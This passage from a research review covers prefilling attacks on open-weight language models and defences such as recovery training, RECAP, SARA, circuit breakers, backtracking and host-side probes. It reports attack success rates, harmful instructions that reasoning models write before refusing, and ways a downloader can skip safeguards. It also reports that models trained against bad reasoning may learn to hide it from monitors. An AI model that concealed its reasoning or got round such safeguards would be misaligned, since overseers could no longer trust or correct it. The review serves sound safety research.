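The rest of their data is evidence against a strong effect. The full DeepSeek-R1, which according to NVIDIA is also a mixture-of-experts model and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, was among the most vulnerable of the fifty. The 30B-A3B 2507 Thinking and Instruct models share a design but had strict rates of 77.7% and 96.6%. When Qwen3 30B-A3B and 32B both answered directly, their rates were 95.5% and 96.6%, so whatever separated them is related to the reasoning stage.

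### Training, architecture and precision

Architecture is the easiest possible cause to rule out, at least for one pair of models. FriendliAI's *Qwen3 30B A3B Thinking 2507* lists 30.5 billion parameters, 48 layers and 128 groups of experts, eight of which process each token. Qwen's model card gives the same numbers for the Instruct version, which it describes as an update of the original model's direct mode. The change in behaviour between the hybrid and 2507 models at this size must therefore come from training or from how the models run. Architecture cannot be ruled out for Llama, where Meta moved from dense models to mixture-of-experts between generations 3 and 4, or for DeepSeek's small models, where the base model changed from Llama to Qwen. In those cases, a flat prefilled rate still shows that the changes together did not improve recovery, but two opposite effects could have cancelled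 out.

Numerical precision also complicates the comparison. People often quantise very large models, storing each parameter in fewer bits to save memory. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, roughly ten times the memory of the type of graphics processor that Struppek and colleagues list in their set-up. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes. The results don't include any of the fifty models at two levels of precision. If quantisation weakens or strengthens refusal, its effect would be mixed up with that of size, and also with that of generation wherever the newer model is much larger. This problem is least likely to affect the equal-sized Qwen pairs.

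That leaves training, about which the companies have published little. *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the training data and methods of the 235-billion-parameter 2507 models as undisclosed, apart from the name of a reinforcement-learning method. Qwen's card for the 30B-A3B Instruct model highlights reasoning, coding, knowledge in more languages and "markedly better alignment" with what users prefer. The alignment results come from tests of instruction-following and writing, which do not measure whether the model refuses harmful requests. Nothing in the card suggests that Alibaba trained the model to recover from a harmful start, and the prefilled rates of the Instruct models are consistent with that.

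One known difference that could matter for the Thinking models is an increased thinking length, mentioned in FriendliAI's copy of the model card. The model writes more before its final answer, which gives it more chances to start refusing but also more room to write harmful text before it does. This alone could explain the lower strict rates of the 2507 Thinking models, without any safety training aimed at prefills.

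## What the reasoning stage changes

In the fifty-model comparison, resistance to prefilling improved most clearly in Qwen models that reason before answering. Reasoning may help because the model can reassess the request and recover before it starts its answer. But the reasoning can also contain harmful text, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can read all of the reasoning.

### How reasoning can help or hurt

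A reasoning model writes a working text $z$, then a marker that ends the reasoning stage, then the answer $y$:

$$P(z, y \mid x) = P(z \mid x) \times P(y \mid x, z).$$

A prefill at the start of the reasoning stage fixes only the first tokens of $z$. The model still writes the rest of its reasoning and the whole answer, and it can abandon the prefilled direction at any point. Reinforcement learning on hard problems also encourages reasoning models to revisit earlier steps and correct them.

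In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found early evidence that longer reasoning makes models more robust. When the hosted models o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned for longer, many kinds of attack succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero, although the models had not been trained against those attacks. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, but only while the reasoning was hidden from the attacker. When the attacker had access to it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

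Suppose, for illustration, that each sentence of reasoning has an independent 0.5% chance of containing something harmful. A 20-sentence reasoning stage would then contain harmful text about 10% of the time, and a 200-sentence stage about 63% of the time, even if the model refuses at the end.

The answer also depends on the reasoning, so unsafe reasoning at the start can lead to an unsafe answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models tended to follow whatever reasoning they received. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of DeepSeek's distilled models and had other models continue it. On StrongREJECT, the share of safe final answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1% for the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 and from 95.2% to 76.7% for the Thinking version of Qwen3 4B. Reasoning from the 32-billion-parameter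 model made weaker models safer, raising the seven-billion-parameter model's share from 35.9% to 63.6%.

Reasoning also affects refusal when there is no prefill. Struppek and colleagues put each ClearHarm request to several models 115 times with the reasoning stage and 115 times without it, using no prefill in either case. The table gives the strict any-strategy ASR in percent. The ranges for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models, come from two ways of skipping the reasoning stage.

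| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 671B (0528) | 83.2 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (January) | 77.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.9 | 8.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.9 | 11.2–12.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.6 | 18.4–29.6 |

Reasoning made the DeepSeek and Qwen models much more likely to produce harmful text and the GPT-OSS models less likely. Part of the increase for DeepSeek and Qwen comes from the scoring, which also counts harmful text in the reasoning, so a model that skips this stage has one fewer place to produce it. Even so, a reasoning stage evidently does not make a model safer by itself. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) argues that writing out the reasoning suppresses a model's existing ability to refuse.

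### Harmful reasoning followed by a refusal

When prefills succeeded against Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking, the harmful text was almost entirely in the reasoning stage, and the final answer was often a refusal. Struppek and colleagues read some of these responses and counted them as successes because the harmful parts were usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. The strict any-strategy ASR was 96.1% for GLM-4.7 and 100% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, compared with 16.2% and 8.9% without prefills.

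A model can give harmful details in its reasoning and then refuse the request even without a prefill. In one case from *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, Qwen3 8B sets out detailed ways to evade a drug test in its reasoning and then refuses.

Struppek and colleagues do not say how often a refusal followed. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* by scoring the reasoning and the final answer separately. One judge checks the reasoning for a "safety-aware" sentence, which recognises the harmful intent and acts on it by refusing, stopping or redirecting. This judge agreed with human raters 95% of the time. Qwen3Guard rates the final answer and, separately, the reasoning as a whole. The reasoning counts as safe if it contains a safety-aware sentence or if Qwen3Guard rates all of it harmless.

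These are their StrongREJECT results in percent, without and with a prefill in the reasoning stage. "Mismatch" is the share of responses in which only one of the two parts is safe.

| Model | Safety-aware reasoning | Safe final answer | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 8B | 89.1 → 52.1 | 99.4 → 97.4 | 5.8 → 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (January) | 49.8 → 39.3 | 53.0 → 50.2 | 23.6 → 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (0528) | 90.7 → 53.4 | 99.4 → 87.9 | 2.6 → 33.2 |
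| DeepSeek-R1 14B (January) | 65.8 → 32.9 | 61.0 → 53.7 | 26.2 → 25.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0 → 97.8 | 100 → 98.7 | 0.0 → 1.6 |

For Gemma 4, a test of final answers alone would show almost no effect of prefilling. The mismatch column shows how much such a test would miss. If $m$ is the mismatch rate and $a$ the share of unsafe final answers, the share $u$ of responses with unsafe reasoning must satisfy

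$$m - a \le u \le m + a.$$

For Gemma 4 with a prefill, $m$ is 37.4% and $a$ is 2.6%, so between 35% and 40% of its responses had unsafe reasoning. Without a prefill, the range is 5% to 6%.

These figures may still understate the harm, because one safety-aware sentence makes the whole reasoning stage count as safe, even if the model has already written out harmful instructions.

Of the two DeepSeek-R1 models with eight billion parameters, the newer one improved mostly in its final answers. After a prefill, the May model gave a safe final answer 87.9% of the time, against 50.2% for the January model. The gap in safety-aware reasoning was much smaller, at 53.4% against 39.3%. This helps explain why the fifty-model comparison, which counted the reasoning, found almost no difference between the two for a persistent attacker with 115 tries.

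Zhou and colleagues call the mismatch "deceptive safety alignment", though their measurements cannot establish the intention to mislead that the name suggests. Their simpler explanation is that developers usually reward only the final answer, so the model learns to distinguish harmful from harmless requests mainly at the point where that answer starts. In three models, they found that the internal states for harmful and harmless requests were much further apart just before the answer than just before the reasoning. Safety training may therefore have its largest effect on the first words after the reasoning in a reasoning model.

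### Whether the late refusal protects anyone

The refusal protects people who see only the final answer. A company that builds a chatbot on one of these models can hide the reasoning from its customers. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain language that does not meet its safety standards and that developers should filter or summarise it before showing it to users.

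A refusal that follows harmful reasoning does not protect anyone from the person running the model, because the model has recovered too late to withhold anything. That person may get less detail than an abliterated model would give, as with Qwen3-Next Thinking, but nobody has tested whether this is because the reasoning ends early.

Existing moderation tools also struggle more to detect risks in reasoning than in final answers, according to *ReasoningShield* (2025). This makes it harder for hosts to screen the reasoning, and it makes judges' scores less certain for reasoning models than for models that answer directly.

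### GPT-OSS

The GPT-OSS models resisted prefills in the reasoning stage far better than any other model in the study. The strict any-strategy ASR on ClearHarm was 25.1% (45 of 179 requests) for GPT-OSS-120B and 25.7% for GPT-OSS-20B. In most cases the model briefly explained why it would not help and then refused. In rare cases it cut its reasoning short and gave the harmful content in the final answer.

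The judges' results again differed widely. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figure was 40.2% with GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone and 84.4% with Qwen3Guard alone. Qwen3Guard flagged at least one answer to 46.9% of the requests even without a prefill, so it seems to flag text that this model often writes. The 25% figure is reasonable as a cautious count of detailed, harmful help, but less suitable as a measure of how rarely the model writes anything unsafe.

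When the researchers bypassed the reasoning stage, the strict any-strategy ASR was at least 99% for both models.

Zhou and colleagues found GPT-OSS-20B even more resistant, with 98.7% of its final answers safe after a prefill on StrongREJECT. The fifty-model study found a strict any-strategy ASR of 25.9% on the same requests. The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues scored one answer per request, whereas the fifty-model study gave an attacker 115 attempts and counted harmful reasoning.

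The GPT-OSS results also raise a problem for the explanation based on rewards. OpenAI says it put no direct optimisation pressure on either model's reasoning, yet GPT-OSS-20B had by far the safest reasoning of the five models that Zhou and colleagues tested. They conclude that supervising the reasoning is necessary for reliable safety, and this model is evidence against that. The results don't show how OpenAI obtained safe reasoning without rewarding it directly, though other parts of the training may have shaped it indirectly.

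### What skipping the reasoning costs

Bypassing the reasoning stage makes GPT-OSS-120B less capable. The model normally solves 96.2% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500. When a prefill was used to skip its reasoning, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the prefilling strategy. Every strategy skipped the reasoning stage, so the 44-point spread must come from the prefills themselves, some of which badly disrupt the text. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell by an average of 14.8 percentage points from a baseline of 70.3%.

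Qwen3-Next's accuracy on MATH-500 fell little or not at all under most prefilling strategies, from baselines of 95.0% for the Thinking variant and 97.5% for Instruct. The Instruct variant has no reasoning stage. The Thinking variant kept its reasoning stage, which Struppek and colleagues could not easily remove because the newer Qwen models largely continued to reason despite the attempt.

This loss of accuracy limits misuse that depends on reasoning. Adapting a procedure to unusual materials or finding out why a step failed takes long chains of correct inference, and a model that has lost up to half of its mathematical accuracy is poorly suited to that. The loss matters much less when someone asks for facts the model already has. Struppek and colleagues make the same point and note that many harmful requests need only factual knowledge. The 99% success rate comes mostly from such requests,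 so it is weak evidence about how much the model would help with a difficult technical project.

The loss of ability may not be a lasting barrier either. A prefill written specifically for GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 92.2% of the ClearHarm requests and lowered the model's scores by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond.

### Training the reasoning stage to recover

Most early methods for making reasoning models safer train them on harmful requests paired with safe reasoning and a refusal. *AdvChain* (2025) describes how a model trained this way learns to imitate reasoning that identifies the risk and justifies the refusal. The model does not learn from these examples how to abandon a harmful line of reasoning. *SAFEPATH* by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trains the model to begin its reasoning about harmful requests with a fixed eight-token safety phrase and leaves the rest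 of the reasoning alone. The method cut harmful responses by up to 90.0% and blocked 83.3% of jailbreak attempts in the January DeepSeek-R1 8B.

A prefill occupies the position where SafePath's safety phrase would go, so SafePath should help little against prefilling. The comparison by Zhou and colleagues supports this.

Peng and colleagues at Meta, Georgia Tech and IBM train models directly on harmful starts. Their method, RECAP, uses reinforcement learning on 5,000 requests: 1,000 harmful, 1,000 harmless but easily mistaken for harmful, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For about half of the requests in the first two groups, they supply the start of the reasoning. Harmful requests get unsafe reasoning from a weaker model, and harmless ones get reasoning that leads to an unnecessary refusal. The model is trained only on the tokens it writes after the supplied text. The reward depends only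 on the final answer, so the model has to abandon the supplied reasoning to earn it.

Reinforcement learning with supplied starts raised the January DeepSeek-R1 8B's share of safe final answers on StrongREJECT, with harmful reasoning supplied, from 45.1% to 98.7%. The same training without supplied starts raised it to 79.2%. The 14-billion-parameter model's share rose from 49.2% to 98.1% with supplied starts and to 80.5% without them. Accuracy on mathematics held steady or improved. On XSTest, a test of unnecessary refusals, the eight-billion-parameter model's share of helpful answers rose from 90.4% to 91.9%.

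The model did worse when the team supplied the start of its reasoning for every harmful training request instead of half, apparently because it no longer learned to begin safe reasoning by itself. When the supplied reasoning was already safe, the model did worse than with no supplied reasoning, since it could earn the reward by continuing what it was given. This agrees with the idea that a model learns little from later tokens when the opening has already settled the outcome.

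In a harder test, Peng and colleagues replaced the entire reasoning stage with harmful text, so that the model wrote only the final answer. The two RECAP-trained models gave safe answers 98.1% and 96.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Repeating the harmful start up to three times lowered the rate of safe answers with RECAP only from 98.7% to 97.4%.

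All of these figures describe final answers. Zhou and colleagues ran RECAP themselves and scored the reasoning too, along with SafePath and two supervised methods of the standard type, STAR-1 and SafeChain. They also tested their own method, SARA, which rewards the reasoning as well as the answer. For a harmful request, the reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\, R_{\text{reasoning}} \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, R_{\text{answer}},$$

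where both $R$ terms on the right are safety ratings between 0 and 1, $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the number of sentences before the first safety-aware one. Suppose the reasoning has ten sentences, the third is safety-aware, and the ratings are 0.9 for the reasoning and 1 for the answer. The reward is then 0.86. If no sentence is safety-aware, the reasoning term is zero and the reward is 0.5, however good the refusal at the end.

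The table gives results on StrongREJECT with prefilled reasoning, in percent.

| Training | 8B (0528), safety-aware reasoning | 8B (0528), safe answer | 14B, safety-aware reasoning | 14B, safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 53.4 | 87.9 | 32.9 | 53.7 |
| STAR-1 | 35.5 | 88.2 | 32.9 | 47.3 |
| SafeChain | 23.6 | 80.8 | 37.7 | 63.6 |
| SafePath | 27.2 | 81.5 | 34.5 | 61.7 |
| RECAP | 57.8 | 99.4 | 70.9 | 99.0 |
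| SARA | 75.1 | 97.4 | 77.0 | 95.9 |

The three methods that never show the model a harmful start did little for the 14-billion-parameter model and reduced safety-aware reasoning in the smaller one. RECAP made nearly all final answers safe in both models, which independently supports the result from Peng and colleagues, but it barely changed the smaller model's reasoning. By the bound above, about 29% of that model's responses still had unsafe reasoning after RECAP, and between 12% and 17% did after SARA. That is an improvement, but far from complete. Both methods also did poorly on H-CoT, an attack on the reasoning stage that the training had not covered, with only 50% to 56% of final answers safe.

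OpenAI argues against training this way because its earlier research found that models punished directly for bad reasoning could learn to hide it while still misbehaving, which would make the reasoning useless for monitoring. This is a strong objection for hosted models, but an attacker who downloads a model can read its reasoning, so harmful reasoning is also harmful output. A developer that leaves it alone to preserve monitoring accepts that attackers can read it. SARA's tests measure only what the text contains, so they do not show whether the retrained models hide anything.

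Some results on safety training for reasoning models in general are less encouraging. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared supervised and reinforcement-learning methods and found that they mostly traded off harmful answers against unnecessary refusals, without making the visible reasoning consistently more deliberative. RECAP and SARA report improvements on both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, but mainly on small distilled models that started with weak safety training.

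Correction from outside the model can also work early in the reasoning. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) describes SafeThink, in which a separate model monitors the reasoning and inserts a short warning when it becomes unsafe. In six models that process images and text, intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough, and attack success fell by 30 to 60 percentage points in several tests. The attacks changed the request and did not use prefills. SafeThink is also an inference-time safeguard, so an attacker who runs the model can leave it out.

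### Real progress or a weak point in a new place

GPT-OSS supports both views. It strongly resists harmful reasoning without an outside filter, so an attacker with a fixed list of prefills gets much less from it than from Qwen3 or DeepSeek-R1. But this resistance depends on the model's own reasoning, which anyone running a downloaded copy can skip. The weak point in such a model has mostly moved to the reasoning stage, and an attacker who skips that stage loses some of the model's ability.

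RECAP comes closer to real progress, because the models it trained refused even when all of their reasoning had been prefilled. In that test, the models still wrote the whole final answer themselves. Peng and colleagues report no test in which an attacker prefilled the answer as well, so it is unclear whether recovery learned in the reasoning stage would carry over to that attack.

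## Experiments in training models to recover

RECAP trains a model to abandon harmful reasoning. Since 2024, researchers have also trained models to recover within the answer itself, which is where a prefill enters an ordinary chat model. In the 2024 experiments, a modest amount of extra training cut the success rate of short prefills from between 42% and 95% to less than 5%. The protection is weaker against prefills much longer than those in the training data, and later fine-tuning can remove it. Some of the strongest defences also rely on software around the model, which a downloader can leave out.

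### Training on answers that turn back

Qi and colleagues built each training example from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model receives the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to write the refusal next. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the training does not make the model more likely to write them. The resulting text switches to a refusal in the middle of a harmful instruction.

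With probability one half, they set $k$ to zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise they drew it at random from 1 to 100. This trained the model to recover at many different points while still refusing plain requests from the first word.

The harmful part of the data consisted of 256 requests, most of them from an earlier collection of attempts to make a model misbehave. None came from the benchmarks used for testing. The chat version of Llama 2 7B wrote the refusals, and a copy whose safeguards the researchers had removed by fine-tuning wrote the harmful answers. To protect the model's ordinary abilities, they mixed in harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction set, and paired each one with the answer that the original model had given. With $(x', y')$ as a harmless instruction and its answer, the training minimises

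$$\alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The first term makes refusal more likely after a harmful start, and the second preserves the model's answers to harmless prompts. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2. Each update used 16 harmful and 64 harmless examples, and training made ten passes through the harmful set, or about 160 updates.

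Suppose, for illustration, that the original model has a 95% chance of beginning a refusal directly after a request, but only a 0.1% chance after 30 harmful tokens. The penalty on the first refusal token is then $-\log 0.95 \approx 0.05$ without the harmful tokens and $-\log 0.001 \approx 6.9$ with them. Nearly all of the learning therefore comes from examples that supply a harmful opening, which ordinary safety data lack.

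The table gives the share of requests that drew a harmful answer, in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Original Llama 2 7B | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
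| Varied randomness settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied randomness settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

Prefilling almost never worked at any of the four lengths, but all four fall within the 100 tokens that the training covered. GCG, an automated search for a string to add to the request, still succeeded on nearly a fifth of the requests. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful passages placed inside a refusal also sometimes still worked after similar training.

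The scoring may make the retrained model look safer than it is. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so an answer that gave some harmful detail before turning back could count as safe. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the finished chat model because Meta has not published its safety-training pipeline. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what the same examples would do as part of a developer's full training.

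### Circuit breakers

Recovery training teaches a model what to write after a harmful opening. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead changed the internal states that would lead the model to finish the harmful answer.

They kept a frozen copy of the original model and trained a second copy through a small set of added parameters. Both copies processed the same harmful texts, and the training pushed the second copy's internal states away from the original's until the two had nothing in common. Both also processed harmless texts, and there the training held the second copy close to the original. With $u$ for internal states on harmful text and $v$ for those on harmless text, the loss is

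$$L = c_s \max\big(0, \cos(u_{\text{old}}, u_{\text{new}})\big) + c_r \, \lVert v_{\text{old}} - v_{\text{new}} \rVert_2.$$

The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, and the maximum stops training from pushing the states past perpendicular. The weight $c_s$ starts high and falls by half during training, while $c_r$ rises from zero to the same final value. Training therefore starts by disrupting harmful processing and increasingly repairs ordinary behaviour as it goes on.

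Llama 3 would normally refuse the harmful requests in the training set and never reach the states that the training is meant to disrupt, so Zou and colleagues deleted the requests and kept only the harmful answers. As a result, the trained model reacts to harmful text in its own answer, whatever came before it, including text that an attacker has prefilled. For one prefilled harmful answer, the trained model's internal states began to diverge from those of the original Llama 3 while it was still processing the prefill.

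The method reduced prefilling success on HarmBench requests from 95.0% to 4.9% for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and from 84.9% to 3.3% for Llama 3 8B. The researchers scored the answers with HarmBench's own classifier and checked its verdicts by hand. This matters because a disrupted model may write nonsense, which keyword matching would count as a success. Without any attack, the original Mistral model complied with 57.8% of the requests and the retrained one with 4.9%, so much of Mistral's gain was ordinary safety that the original model lacked.

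The protection depends on which kinds of harm the training set contains. Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, and each model did best on its own category and on similar ones. Training on broad categories protected against other categories better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime.

A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported that a stronger attack on the numerical form of the input succeeded on every request against both models. The attack requires control over the model's internals, which anyone who downloads the model has. It also succeeded on every request against ordinary versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, so circuit breakers gave no advantage against it. This experiment did not test prefilling, so it does not contradict the low prefilling success rates that Zou and colleagues measured.

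X-Boundary, a related method, had a different problem when researchers applied it to another model family. It also pushes harmful internal states away and holds harmless ones in place. In the comparison that accompanies *ShallowDefend*, it raised the share of safe answers in multi-turn conversations from 59.9% to 86.3% on Llama 3.1 8B, but the published settings barely changed the behaviour of Qwen3 8B. The internal states of Qwen3 are about eighteen times as large as those of Llama 3.1 (182 against 10 on the researchers' measure). The term that holds harmless states in place is a plain distance, so it grew with them and outweighed the term that pushes harmful ones away. After the researchers corrected this, the share of safe answers on Qwen3 rose from 46.1% to 64.6%.

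Zou and colleagues' loss has the same two kinds of term, so it may have the same weakness. A developer who reuses a safety recipe on the next generation's base model can't assume that it still works.

### Backtracking

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, assumed that a model will sometimes write something unsafe and gave it a way to start again. The researchers, at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, added a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model writes this token, the software that serves the model deletes everything before it and shows the user only what follows.

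In the first of two training stages, which resembles the method of Qi and colleagues, the researchers cut an unsafe answer at random points until Llama Guard 2 rated the fragment unsafe, then trained the model to follow the fragment with a reset and a safe answer. The second stage uses preference pairs. Some teach the model to prefer an unsafe fragment followed by a reset and a safe answer over the complete unsafe answer. Others teach it to prefer an uninterrupted safe answer over one that resets without cause and turns unsafe. The researchers needed only about one safety pair for every nine pairs of ordinary conversation. An equal mix made the models much less helpful and hardly any safer.

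The experiments tested base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with 1,033 harmful requests from four public sets. The first stage alone changed little, because Llama reset in only 0.2% of its answers and Gemma in 2.4%. After the second stage, Llama reset in 49.9% and Gemma in 60.6%. Llama then gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, and Gemma did so 6.1% of the time, compared with 10.6%.

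These results are for plain requests, so they are weak evidence about recovery from a prefill. Zhang, Chi and colleagues also report better protection against four attacks, including one designed to break the method. Llama Guard 2 both selected the training data and judged the answers, which may favour the models trained on its judgements.

Backtracking changes little for someone who runs the model on their own computer. The model outputs a reset token, but the serving software deletes the unsafe text, so a user who controls that software can read both the unsafe text and the refusal that follows. The user can also make the reset token less likely. The researchers did this to save time, and at their strongest setting the model gave about twice as many unsafe answers.

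Later versions are designed to edit long answers. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes a model that returns to any earlier point and replaces only the offending passage, since a full reset discards pages of good text when one sentence is toxic. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs the type of violation and how far to go back. The same paper reports that a chat model trained on data generated with the 2025 method did significantly worse than an ordinary one on general conversation. Both versions make the method more useful to a company that serves a model, but someone who downloads the model can still see the deleted text.

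### Prefills longer than the training examples

If a model is trained to recover only within the first 100 tokens, an attacker can supply a longer prefill. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested this in *Any-Depth Alignment* on versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B that had received the kind of recovery training Qi and colleagues introduced. In their summary, the models refused about 40% of the time after 500 harmful tokens. Their detailed results for Gemma 2 are somewhat better. The trained model refused 47.0% to 61.3% of requests, depending on the request set, while the original model almost never refused.

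The training therefore had a clear effect well beyond the range it covered, but roughly half of the requests still succeeded. The researchers call this an arms race between the depth of the attack and the depth of the training.

A 500-token prefill is also harder for an attacker to obtain than a short agreeable opening. The researchers got their harmful texts from a GPT model they had deliberately misaligned through fine-tuning. An attacker who already has several hundred words of a harmful answer may have less need for the target model, although they could use a weaker model to write the opening and a stronger one to complete it.

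The depth test in *ShallowDefend* produced different results for two model families. The defence trains models with reinforcement learning on multi-turn conversations, half of them harmful, and rewards either the right decision before the reply or a safe reply. For the depth test, the researchers fixed the decision as a refusal, added the first $k$ tokens of a harmful reply after it, and let the model continue. They used 104 harmful conversations held out from training.

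Before training, a few prefilled tokens removed most of the safety provided by the fixed refusal in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. After training, Llama stayed safe against short prefills and weakened gradually as the prefills grew longer. Training helped Qwen3 only a little, and with longer prefills its trained and untrained versions became equally unsafe. The researchers published these results as curves without giving numbers in the text, so the size of the gap is only roughly known. They note that every curve eventually falls, and that they did not design the defence for attackers who can write into the model's answer.

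They don't isolate the reason the results differ between the two families. One candidate is that they trained Qwen3 with its reasoning stage switched on, whereas Llama 3.1 has none. The Qwen3 result also fits their experience with the other defences they compared. They adjusted four of these for Qwen3, and each needed at least one change to its settings before it improved on the original model at all, although the unchanged settings had worked on Llama.

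### Defences that the host has to run

The strongest results against long prefills come from a defence that does not change the model's weights. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that the marker that opens the assistant's turn produces a clear internal signal of harm, even when it appears in the middle of an answer. They built two defences on this finding.

In the first method, called rethinking, the software copies the unfinished answer at regular intervals, inserts the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the model refuses, the software stops the answer there. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original answer. In the second method, a probe reads the model's internal state at the inserted marker and stops the answer if the state looks harmful. This method kept refusals near 100% for prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. The open-weight models in the study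 included versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and GPT-OSS, and one of DeepSeek's small distilled models.

For Gemma 2 9B, the table gives the range of refusal rates over four request sets after a 500-token harmful prefill.

| Defence | Where it works | Requests refused or stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0–1.3% |
| Recovery training | Weights | 47.0–61.3% |
| Rethinking | Host | 79.2–93.6% |
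| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | Host | 91.0–94.9% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | Host | 95.0–99.2% |
| Probe | Host | 99.7–100% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to recovery training, because the retrained model has to write a recognisable refusal within 50 tokens, while the probe or a separate classifier only has to flag the text it receives. Even so, every defence that ran outside the weights did much better than recovery training, the only one built into them.

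The probe's near-perfect rates may be partly due to its training data. It was trained on harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT model, and the test prefills came from a misaligned GPT model. The requests were different, but the probe may partly be detecting the style of its source. This is less of a concern in other tests, where the attacked model wrote the harmful text itself. In those tests, four attacks that change the request succeeded more than half the time on Gemma 2 9B without a defence, and 2% of the time with the probe.

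Zou and colleagues tried something similar in 2024, with a probe that monitored every token of the answer. Averaged over five settings, none of which was a prefilling attack, their best probe lowered the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B from 32.6% to 6.8%, and circuit breakers lowered it to 3.1%. The attackers in these tests did not know about the probe or try to evade it.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that a user who controls the software can disable the checks, and recommend the method for models hosted on a company's servers. On Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, one such model, rethinking raised the refusal rate to more than 95% after prefills of 500 tokens. Without it, the model refused less than a quarter of the requests after prefills of only 100 tokens.

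Bach and colleagues tried to move a defence of this type into the weights. Contrastive decoding, their correction during writing that nearly stopped four-token prefills, needs the base model in memory next to the chat model and an extra calculation for every token. They therefore trained a model to behave as if the correction were always on. The training penalises the tokens that the base model prefers more strongly in harmful contexts, and has the model imitate a "teacher" whose score for each token is

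$$z_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\, z_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\, z_{\text{base}}.$$

For example, suppose a refusing token scores 3 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, and a complying token scores 2 and 4, respectively. The teacher scores them 3.4 and 1.6, so the refusing token's lead grows from 1 in the chat model to 1.8. Bach and colleagues report that this method, targeted completion, cut attack success by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models. They don't report tests with the much longer prefills that defeated recovery training in *Any-Depth Alignment*.

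Sorted by where they work, the defences look like this.

| Defence | Part in the weights | Part that the host runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | All of it | None |
| Circuit breakers | All of it | None |
| Targeted completion | All of it | None |
| ShallowDefend | Trained assessment, decision and reply | A system prompt that asks for the assessment and decision |
| Backtracking | The decision to reset | Deletion of the text before the reset |
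| Contrastive decoding | None | A second model and a correction for every token |
| Any-Depth Alignment | None | Regular checks during the answer |
| Probe on every token | None | The probe and the stop signal |

Anyone who downloads the model gets the items in the second column of this table but can leave out those in the third. With ShallowDefend, they can omit the instructions that make the model decide before it replies. The remaining protection then depends on how much of the training still works without those instructions.

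### Wrongly refused requests and lost ability

Recovery training reduced Llama 2's general quality only slightly. In a comparison with an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions, the original Llama 2 won 51.8% of the time and the retrained version won 49.5%. Circuit breakers kept conversation and knowledge scores within about 1% of the original models' scores, but they raised the refusal rate on real user conversations from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

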